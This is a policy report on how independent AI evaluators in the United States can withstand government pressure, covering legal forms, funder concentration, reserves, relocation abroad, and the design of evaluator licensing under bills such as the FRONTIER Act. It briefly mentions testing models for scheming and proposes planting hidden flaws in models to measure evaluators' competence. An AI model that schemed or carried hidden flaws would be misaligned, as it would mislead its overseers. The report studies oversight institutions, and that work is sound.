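An American evaluator that expects trouble from its own government should probably remain a public charity, work towards getting no more than a quarter of its income from any one funder, and build up a reserve early. Officials can put pressure on it under any legal form, so the choice of funders matters more. The sample evaluator could survive for ten months after losing its main foundation, or for two years after losing its largest donor if its funding were spread more widely. Moving abroad is expensive and creates new legal problems, so it makes sense only as a last resort.

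### What each legal form exposes

| Form | Main protection | Where officials can apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Deductible gifts, simple foundation grants, a slow revocation process | Its exemption and its donors |
| 501(c)(4) group | Freedom to lobby; no donor names filed with the IRS | Its exemption, and a smaller pool of donors |
| Public benefit corporation | No exemption to revoke | Its customers and investors |
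| University centre | The host's lawyers and tax status | The host's federal grants and foreign students |
| Linked organisations in two countries | One can continue if the other closes | Foreign-agent registration; two governments instead of one |

Most of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits, including METR, Redwood Research, SecureBio and Transluce, which builds tools for studying how AI systems behave. Officials can threaten a charity's tax exemption, but they can't revoke it without an audit and an internal appeal.

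A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group can lobby as much as it likes for its purpose, and since 2020 it hasn't had to give the IRS its donors' names. But donors can't deduct their gifts, and foundations have to supervise grants to it as closely as grants to a group that has lost charity status. Changing to this form would therefore do the sample evaluator much of the same harm it fears from revocation.

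A public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users, chose this form in January 2026. It had previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal and tax status to a project. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its work was growing and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission first.

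Apollo has no tax exemption to lose, but the FTC Act clearly covers it. As a business, it also can't use the nonprofit route around the H-1B visa lottery. It depends on customers, and its mission directors can't make a nervous customer renew a contract. The new form also brings a conflict of interest, because Apollo is developing software that monitors AI agents and wants to sell it first to companies at the frontier of building or using them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the frontier companies. An evaluator that sold monitoring software to a company it tested would struggle to meet that condition.

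A university centre can use its host's lawyers, but the host can tire of supporting it, as Stanford's disinformation researchers found. A host can also close a centre for its own reasons. In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre for research on AI risk. The institute had willing donors but couldn't take their money without the university's permission, and it closed in April 2024.

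### Whose money is safest

An evaluator can take money from AI companies, governments or philanthropists, and any of these funders can use that money as leverage. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators disagree about how much company money they can take and still meet that standard.

According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organization generally charges the companies it tests a fair market fee, never one that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from them. This stops a company from paying for a particular answer, but an unhappy customer can still hire another evaluator next time.

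METR now refuses both company money and gifts from company employees. Its founder once said, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that it was open to employees' gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. METR's first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes the award, which it shared with RAND.

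Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal gifts. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves and hadn't yet done any paid evaluations. It deserves credit for publishing these figures, but an official could quote them to dismiss its findings about a rival of Anthropic. The policy also counts only donors who work for a developer when they give, so the total would omit a gift from someone who resigned last month with $50 million in shares.

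Companies can dilute their influence by paying into a common fund. The AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million, got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the fund paid for a SecureBio test of whether AI models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. No single company can end such a fund by withdrawing, but all of them could withdraw under the same government pressure. Also, $10 million would cover the sample evaluator's costs for only three months.

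Public money exposes an evaluator to cancellations like the NSF's. That leaves philanthropy, where a few donors supply much of the money.

The largest of them is probably Coefficient Giving. In 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical AI safety proposals, as much as the sample evaluator spends in a year. It supports Redwood Research and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $50.1 million in gifts with stated amounts, of which about $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch also earns fees from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is somewhat lower. If officials frightened this one funder away, they could hurt several organisations at once without mentioning any of them. The field wouldn't lose all its funding, though, since METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters.

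Future donations may be larger but no less concentrated. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Nobody knows how much of that would go to evaluation, but 1% could pay for ten organisations the size of the sample evaluator.

A fall in AI share prices could then cut an evaluator's budget. Suppose the sample evaluator's main foundation holds mostly AI shares, and those shares lose half their value. If the foundation halves its grant, the evaluator loses $12 million a year, and its reserve lasts 20 months. An evaluator's own warning could contribute to the fall. A government could also cause it by restricting the company, perhaps without considering the evaluator.

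### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Some people with no obvious wish to protect AI companies support the administration's complaint that evaluators are too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind the open letter. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Coefficient Giving's main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, fit this description because they invested early in Anthropic, although they have since moved that stake into a charitable vehicle.

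Bak-Coleman questions whether outsiders have reason to trust the results, but he doesn't claim to have caught anyone changing them. He borrows his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, in which METR asks staff to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about environmental inspectors funded by charities tied to oil companies. Gyges adds that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that METR itself has disclosed strong social ties between its employees and theirs.

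People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that the Forum published in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters of the standard. Its rules on independence include these:

- The developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
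- The evaluator must publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy.
- It must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation, and complete a checklist about them.

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not recent jobs or pending offers. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still correctly "No". A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and his old job doesn't appear in that report's checklist.

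Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025, became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't stop the arrangement. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. His other complaints are that AEF-1 is too lenient about family and friends, can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

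Bak-Coleman is right about recent employment, and the Forum could easily fix the gap by copying the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Evaluators could still hire from AI companies, as long as they reported it. In the Forum's defence, the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers a job offer already, and Bak-Coleman's source for the talks with Anthropic is METR's own disclosure. No public reply to his second post had appeared by 5 December 2026, two days after he published it.

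The donor problem has no easy fix. If evaluators refused money from everyone with a stake in AI companies, they would have to rely on fewer philanthropists or on governments. In its letter, the Forum asks companies not to retaliate against embedded evaluators and asks for funding that continues after an unflattering finding, but it does not mention retaliation by governments. An evaluator could meet every condition in the letter and still get all its money from one foundation that a single official could frighten into ending its grants.

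### How long the money lasts

If the sample evaluator lost its main foundation's funding, it would draw $2 million a month from its reserve, which would last ten months. Media Matters waited about that long for the FTC to withdraw its demand.

If the evaluator immediately cuts its costs to $30 million, which means losing about 20 of its 80 staff, the reserve lasts 17 months. But managers usually delay dismissing people in the hope of good news. If they take three months to make the cuts, they spend $6 million of the reserve first, and it lasts 15 months in total.

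Now suppose the same evaluator has no funder above 25%. Two foundations give $10 million each and a third gives $4 million, replacing the single $24 million grant. Everything else stays the same.

| What happens | Yearly income left | Reserve lasts at $40 million costs | Reserve lasts at $30 million costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present donors: the main foundation stops | $16 million | 10 months | 17 months |
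| No funder above 25%: the largest stops | $30 million | 24 months | Indefinitely |
| No funder above 25%: the two largest stop | $20 million | 12 months | 24 months |
| No funder above 25%: all three foundations stop | $16 million | 10 months | 17 months |

With its present donors, the evaluator would need a $48 million reserve to last two years without cuts, so spreading the same income across three foundations would help as much as adding $28 million to its reserve. This change would also raise its public support from 35% to 39%, making it less likely that the IRS could reclassify it as a private foundation.

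The benefit of having several funders depends on their making separate decisions. Suppose each foundation has a 5% chance of withdrawing in a given year. With one large foundation, the evaluator has a 5% chance of losing $24 million. With three that decide independently, the chance that at least one withdraws is about 14%, but the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. If all three would react in the same way to a threat from the Treasury, the chance of losing them all is 5% again. An evaluator should therefore look for funders who differ in their politics, advisers and sources of wealth.

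A strict cap on any one funder's share of the budget can also cause the loss of funding that a hostile government would want. The sample evaluator gets $16 million a year from everyone except its main foundation. If it adopted a 25% cap now, it could accept only $5.3 million from that foundation, and its budget would shrink to $21.3 million. It would do better to keep the whole grant while it looks for other donors, and to ask the foundation to pay a year ahead. The extra $24 million in the bank would extend its survival from 10 months to 22. That money would be harder to protect if the IRS revoked the evaluator's tax exemption, since a grant paid early could become taxable.

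### Reserves, lawyers and records

A reserve helps only if the evaluator is free to spend it, and donors often restrict gifts to particular projects. If $8 million of the sample evaluator's reserve were restricted, the remaining $12 million would last six months.

How a nonprofit invests its reserve also matters. Epoch AI holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. That makes sense if the main worry is very rapid AI progress, but a crash in those shares would shrink the reserve just as donors with AI fortunes were cutting their gifts. An evaluator that owned shares in the companies it tests would also have a financial interest in the results. Transluce avoids this conflict by holding no equity in AI developers.

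The evaluator also needs money for lawyers, and it should hire them before an official writes to it. Evaluators could share the cost through a common fund. If ten of them each paid in $300,000 a year, the fund would collect $3 million in its first year, enough for one $2 million case. The fund would work if an official targeted one group, but it would run out quickly if officials targeted three at once. It would also need reliable backers. Reporters Shield, a membership scheme that helps news organisations fight lawsuits, got its seed money from USAID, the US foreign-aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

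Good records make an evaluator easier to defend in court. It should keep a dated note of every contact with officials, because a retaliation claim usually depends on evidence of motive. It should also record who proposed each briefing to Congress, since FARA's test depends on whether a foreign principal requested the work. If it writes down its test plan and publication criteria before seeing a result, it can later show that no funder changed the finding.

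Keeping more records also gives a committee more to subpoena. An evaluator can limit this by keeping records of final decisions and the reasons for them, and by deleting routine drafts and chat messages on a schedule set long before it expects a demand.

### Keeping advocacy separate

An evaluator can avoid many disputes by not lobbying. Epoch AI neither lobbies nor recommends policies, though it will explain what a proposed rule would do, for example by estimating how many developers the rule would cover. This approach removes the easiest legal arguments against a research group, but it may also prevent the people who best understand a danger from saying what lawmakers should do about it.

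Other groups set up a second organisation to lobby. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a 501(c)(4) partner, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The charity must not subsidise its partner's lobbying beyond the charity's own lobbying limit, so the two need separate accounts, a written agreement on shared staff and rent, and timesheets for anyone who works for both. Investigators will check these records for mistakes.

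A similar name can weaken the arrangement further, because if the advocacy group attacks a senator, few people will care that the evaluator has a different board. The sample evaluator's lobbying limit is only $1 million of a $40 million budget, so it would probably gain little from a partner. It could instead publish its results and let existing advocacy groups use them.

### Moving abroad

Two organisations funded by George Soros left Budapest under pressure from Viktor Orbán's government, and their experiences show what makes an organisation hard to move. In April 2017, Hungary's parliament required foreign universities to have a campus in their home country and an agreement between the two governments. Central European University (CEU), which awarded American-accredited degrees, arranged courses with Bard College in New York to meet the campus requirement, but the Hungarian government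 wouldn't sign the agreement. In December 2018, CEU announced it would move its American degrees to Vienna, and it began teaching them there in autumn 2019.

CEU had to find a campus, obtain Austrian accreditation and run two sites during the move. Its Hungarian employees had to relocate, commute or leave their jobs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2020 that the Hungarian law violated EU law, but by then the university had been teaching in Vienna for a year.

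The Open Society Foundations, Soros's grant-making network, moved faster. It announced in May 2018 that it would transfer its Budapest operations, with more than 100 staff, to Berlin, and opened the Berlin office within months. A funder can work wherever it has people and a bank account. The foundations continued to support Hungarian groups from Germany, but those groups were still in Hungary and subject to Orbán's laws.

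An AI evaluator would find moving harder than a foundation did, because its access depends on where it is. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's workspace and equipment, and it couldn't do the same job from London. Moving or replacing staff would also be expensive. If half of the sample evaluator's 80 employees agreed to move, at $60,000 each, and the rest were replaced at $250,000 each (half of what the evaluator spends per employee in a year), the total would be $12.4 million. That is more than 60% of its reserve, and it doesn't include office rent.

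An evaluator that moved abroad would be harder for Americans to fund. Individuals generally can't deduct gifts made directly to a foreign charity, and foundations would have to do extra checks. The evaluator would also lose First Amendment protection, which doesn't cover foreign organisations operating abroad.

Opening a foreign affiliate while staying in the United States is cheaper, but it can leave the organisation more exposed. A London affiliate would be a foreign principal under FARA, so the American staff might have to register as foreign agents if its director asked them to brief a senator. The affiliate would also give a hostile official the kind of evidence of foreign links that Senator Cruz used against GovAI. If the sample evaluator moved half its reserve to London to fund the affiliate, the American organisation could survive the loss of its main foundation's funding for only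 five months.

An affiliate is safest if it has its own board, donors and staff, and each organisation decides for itself whom to brief. But the more independent the affiliate is, the less the American evaluator can count on it to continue the same work. A cheaper precaution is to give an established foreign research group a copy of the evaluator's methods and test questions, with a licence to use them if the evaluator closes. The copy would have to leave out developers' confidential material, so the group could repeat the tests only on models that a developer let it use or that anyone can download.

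## Writing rules for evaluators that outlast a change of government

A law that requires AI companies to use outside evaluators also gives officials a new power over those evaluators, because someone has to decide who qualifies. The safest law would divide that decision among several bodies, pay evaluators from a levy on developers, and let an evaluator keep working until a court ruled on its removal. No proposal before Congress appears to do all of this. The FRONTIER Act has many safeguards against evaluators who are too close to the AI industry, but hardly any against officials who want to remove an evaluator.

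### Four ways to arrange outside evaluation

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside auditor. The auditor would check each year whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework was good enough. Only verification organisations would need a federal licence. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for using specialists' expertise instead of writing technical standards into law.

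LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The July text would stop states from passing new laws on auditing frontier developers. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

Anthropic's own draft AI bill, which Politico published in October, relies on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates attacked it.

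California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025. Under its original text, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers who volunteered for certification would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The bill does not appear to have become law before the legislative session ended in August 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched and found nobody suitable. They also promise to give some outside researchers free access and not to retaliate against those who test and publish in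 good faith. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models.

| Proposal | Who approves evaluators | Who picks one for a developer | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A Commerce Department official | The developer, from those with a licence | The official must revoke the licence on any of six findings |
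| Anthropic's draft | Nobody | The developer | There is no licence to revoke |
| SB 813, 2025 text | The state attorney general | The developer, if it wants certification | The attorney general revokes it |
| EU code | Nobody | The developer | There is no approval to withdraw |

### Who approves evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing evaluators. The bill creates the position in a definition that says only that the commerce secretary appoints the under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this. The under secretary would have no fixed term and would not need Senate confirmation, so the commerce secretary could presumably dismiss an under secretary for licensing an evaluator the secretary disliked.

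A licence applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its testing plan is adequate. A hostile official could decide that METR fails the first requirement because its staff have friends at AI companies. That decision would be hard to overturn, since serious critics already say something similar. The bill also requires the GAO to report every year on evaluators' independence from the industry. The bill's licensing rules don't mention independence from the government, so a defence contractor's reliance on federal business wouldn't count against it.

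The under secretary could also block the whole system by never licensing a verification organisation. Under the July text, the largest developers don't have to hire one until a year after the under secretary licenses the first that can take on the work. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for deciding each application and providing for a provisional licence if the under secretary missed it.

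Congress could also let evaluators get approval from either the Commerce Department or any of several states, so that a hostile administration couldn't exclude one on its own. University accreditors lack this protection because they depend on the education secretary alone. In California, SB 813 would have given the power to approve evaluators to the attorney general, who is elected and doesn't answer to the governor. Evaluators might look for the most lenient state, so the federal law would need minimum requirements that applied everywhere.

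Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, so a hostile official could not use licensing against them. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company that a capricious executive branch has targeted. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that auditors would "inevitably compete with each other" to offer cheap and undemanding audits. He is probably right, because a developer that can hire anyone has little reason to choose a strict evaluator, and honest evaluators could lose work to careless ones.

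### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays

Developers choose their own evaluators under all four arrangements, so a government can influence the choice by pressuring developers, as the FTC did with the advertising groups that used NewsGuard. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the auditor's pay from depending on the result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on pay, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An unhappy developer could still hire someone else the following year, which is also a risk to Apollo Research's fees.

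*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat's factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random. These auditors were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment contributed.

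Random assignment would also make government interference easier to see. An official who wanted to keep one evaluator away from OpenAI would have to remove that evaluator from the draw or tamper with the result, instead of making a private phone call. The draw would have to leave out evaluators who lacked the right expertise. An embedded team takes months to learn how a company works, so each assignment should probably last two or three years.

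A levy on developers could pay for this. To support three organisations the size of the sample evaluator, it would have to raise $120 million a year. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $20 million. That would be 0.6% of the roughly $3.3 billion a year that a company only just meeting the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the largest developers would spend on AI. The Supreme Court upheld a comparable levy on telephone companies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private body administers that levy under a federal agency's control.

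Evaluators should receive their funding by a fixed formula, because an official who has to request it can choose not to. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't depend on Congress each year. But in February 2025, its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

### Grounds for withdrawing approval

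The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to revoke a verification organisation's licence after finding any of the following:

- its testing plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- it has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry
- models it verified don't reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless it had reported the problem and the developer ignored its advice
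- technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to meet its other duties under the Act

SB 813's original text contained a very similar list. The easiest of these grounds to abuse is obsolete methods, because tests of frontier models go out of date within months and an official could find an outdated one at any evaluator. The unacceptable risk ground is also vague. Under the Act, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which people can judge very differently. An administration that disliked a developer could decide that the developer's model failed this standard, and then revoke the licence of the evaluator that had passed it.

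None of the six grounds directly punishes an evaluator for raising too many alarms. An administration that wanted fewer warnings would have to rely on one of the vaguer grounds, and its real motive might be hard to prove.

Congress could reduce the risk by giving an evaluator with outdated methods 180 days to replace them, and by allowing immediate suspension of a licence only for failings such as fraud or a leak of a developer's secrets. The bill already provides for expert panels to advise on revocation. They would be a better safeguard if the under secretary needed their agreement and if an outside body, such as the National Academies, nominated their members.

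### Who may suppress a report

Under the July text, a verification organisation sends its full report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other things, but has to describe what it removed and why.

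A hostile government could ask the developer to remove an embarrassing finding on national-security grounds. The developer might well agree, since it wouldn't want the finding published either. Federal officials and state attorneys general who have opted into the system can object that a redaction is too broad, but the bill gives the evaluator no such right. The under secretary decides the dispute, and so might judge a redaction that the administration itself had requested.

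The state attorneys general are still a useful protection. Any of them can sign up to receive the assessment reports, so officials of both parties would probably know about a serious finding even if the White House wanted it kept quiet. Both the developer and the evaluator must also keep the unredacted report for at least five years, which is longer than a presidential term.

Congress could also give evaluators the right, which METR negotiated with Anthropic, to say publicly whether their conclusions depend heavily on redacted evidence. It could let evaluators publish their main conclusions themselves and have a judge read the disputed passages in private. Courts rarely let the government forbid publication in advance, but they do enforce confidentiality agreements, so the law would have to prevent agreements with developers from removing these rights.

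### Who hears appeals

The FRONTIER Act's licensing sections provide no appeal for a rejected evaluator. It could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and argue that the decision was arbitrary. The APA also normally requires an agency to warn a licence holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before starting to revoke its licence. But agencies can skip the warning when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", and an official could easily claim that catastrophic AI risk meets that condition.

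The delay could do more harm than the final decision. Suppose the sample evaluator got half of its $40 million a year from a levy on developers, and lost that money when it lost its licence. If a court took 171 days to restore the licence, as long as Anthropic waited for its ruling in California, the evaluator would lose about $9.4 million, nearly half its $20 million reserve. It would probably also lose its place inside the companies, and its staff would start looking for other jobs.

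The solution is to leave the licence in force during an appeal, just as a charity keeps its tax exemption while it appeals inside the IRS. Congress could send these cases straight to a federal appeals court and set a deadline for a ruling. If the government had evidence that the evaluator was dangerous, it could ask the court for an immediate suspension, but it would have to present that evidence to a judge before the evaluator lost its income, instead of months afterwards.

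Anthropic's draft would require the government to petition a federal court to block a dangerous model, and the judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. That gives a lot of protection to a company whose model might soon cause a disaster. The same rule would better suit a dispute over an evaluator's licence, because leaving an evaluator in place for a few more months is much less dangerous than leaving such a model in use.

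### Letting the government do the testing

Some campaigners worry more about companies than about officials. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. Several bills would go further and have the government test models itself.

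Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, according to Transformer. Schiff had called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies, Transformer reports. Its sponsors promise due process and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*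 (2026).

A government evaluator doesn't need donors or a tax exemption, and it can use classified information about weapons. But an administration that dislikes its work can stop it without a pretext. NIST's AI Safety Institute, for example, had no authorizing statute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. In its AI plan the next month, the White House told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. CAISI published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September.

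CAISI's findings on DeepSeek may well be right, and it kept working with American developers on security flaws. But nobody outside the government could stop its priorities from changing. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law. That would have made CAISI harder to abolish but not necessarily more independent, since the commerce secretary would still have appointed its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

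The UK's institute has done better than CAISI, probably because successive British governments have wanted it, though a future one might not. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to test models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Like CAISI, it had no statute of its own when ministers changed its name and remit, and it relied on developers for voluntary access.

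Government evaluators also have fewer rights than private ones. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If METR publishes an unwelcome finding and officials punish it, METR can sue for retaliation. A CAISI scientist who put the same finding in an official report would have to rely on whistleblower laws, which cover less.

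A public evaluator is also limited by its capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan for CAISI to test every frontier model before release. Under the plan, CAISI couldn't have blocked a release, and a developer could have released its model if CAISI missed its deadline. A hostile government could therefore defeat the plan just by cutting CAISI's staff. A public evaluator is still worth having, as long as developers must also give private evaluators access.

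### What happened to the audit regulator

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act still lacks truly independent verification. Accounting had the same problem in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company the year before and $27 million from other work. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects and disciplines the firms that audit public companies.

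Congress gave the PCAOB a good deal of protection. Fees on public companies and brokers provide most of its money, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. The SEC also appoints the board's five members and could originally dismiss them only for serious misconduct or failure to do their jobs. The board's penalties against accounting firms normally don't take effect while the SEC reviews them. When the board criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months to give the firm time to fix the problem.

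In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), an accounting firm that had received a critical inspection challenged the board's existence. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the board's members had too much job protection. Only the SEC commissioners could dismiss them, and the Court assumed that the president needed a good reason to dismiss a commissioner. The Court struck down the members' protection but left the board in place.

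Both parties have since used the SEC's power over the board. In June 2021, under a Democratic chairman, the SEC dismissed the board's Republican-era head, William Duhnke, after Democratic senators had asked for his removal. In July 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's new Republican chairman, asked Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. The board's inspections continued throughout.

In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the abolition didn't belong in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, and the Senate dropped it. Outside a budget bill, the abolition would have needed 60 votes. The board's fees and nonprofit form did not prevent the House vote. The board survived because Congress had created it by statute, which is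 hard to repeal, whereas CAISI's predecessor had no such statute.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for a new regulator

Congress has often tried to protect regulators by giving them fixed terms. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that a president couldn't dismiss an FTC commissioner over policy. President Trump did so anyway in March 2025, dismissing both of the FTC's Democrats. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in the lower courts. In September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, whether to overrule the 1935 decision. At the hearing that December, most of the justices seemed ready to side with the president.

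Anyone who designs an AI regulator should therefore assume that the president can dismiss its leaders. A bipartisan five-member commission would look more independent than the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, but a president might be able to dismiss every member who resisted. Fixed terms may still be worth including because they make a dismissal more conspicuous, but other protections shouldn't depend on them.

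Private evaluators such as METR have an advantage because the president can't dismiss their staff. But Congress can't give private groups the final say over government decisions, so an agency would still have to supervise any private body that issued licences. The best protections work even if the agency's head is hostile. They include automatic payments, state approval, and court review before a licence ends.

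### Evaluators who deserve to lose their approval

Each of these protections would also help a bad evaluator. A lazy one would keep its levy income and its licence while it appealed, and one that hoped for jobs at the companies it tested could call any investigation political. The audit profession shows that the danger is real. In 2019 KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff obtained secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. They got the lists through people who worked at the PCAOB or had left it for KPMG.

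The FRONTIER Act would make the problem worse by shielding licensed verification organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Lawsuits could succeed only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and said verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would hold them accountable mainly through the threat of losing their licence. If Congress made licences harder to revoke, it should also let victims sue over gross negligence, perhaps with a cap on damages so that evaluators could buy insurance.

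Congress could also make competence easier to measure. Researchers can train hidden flaws into a model and see whether an evaluator finds them. Suppose every evaluator had to examine 20 such models a year and failed if it caught the flaws in 12 or fewer. A good evaluator that catches 80% of flaws on average would fail about 3% of the time, and one that catches only half would fail about 87% of the time. If an evaluator lost its licence only after failing two years in a row, the good one would have about a 0.1% chance of losing it in any two-year period, and the bad one about a 75% chance.

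The flaws planted for such a test may not resemble natural ones, and a hostile official could choose flaws that put one evaluator at a disadvantage. Giving every evaluator the same models and publishing them afterwards would make that kind of bias harder. The test also wouldn't catch an evaluator that found a flaw in a real model and kept quiet to please the developer. Catching that would take a second evaluator, which could repeat a sample of the first one's work, as the inspectors in Gujarat did.
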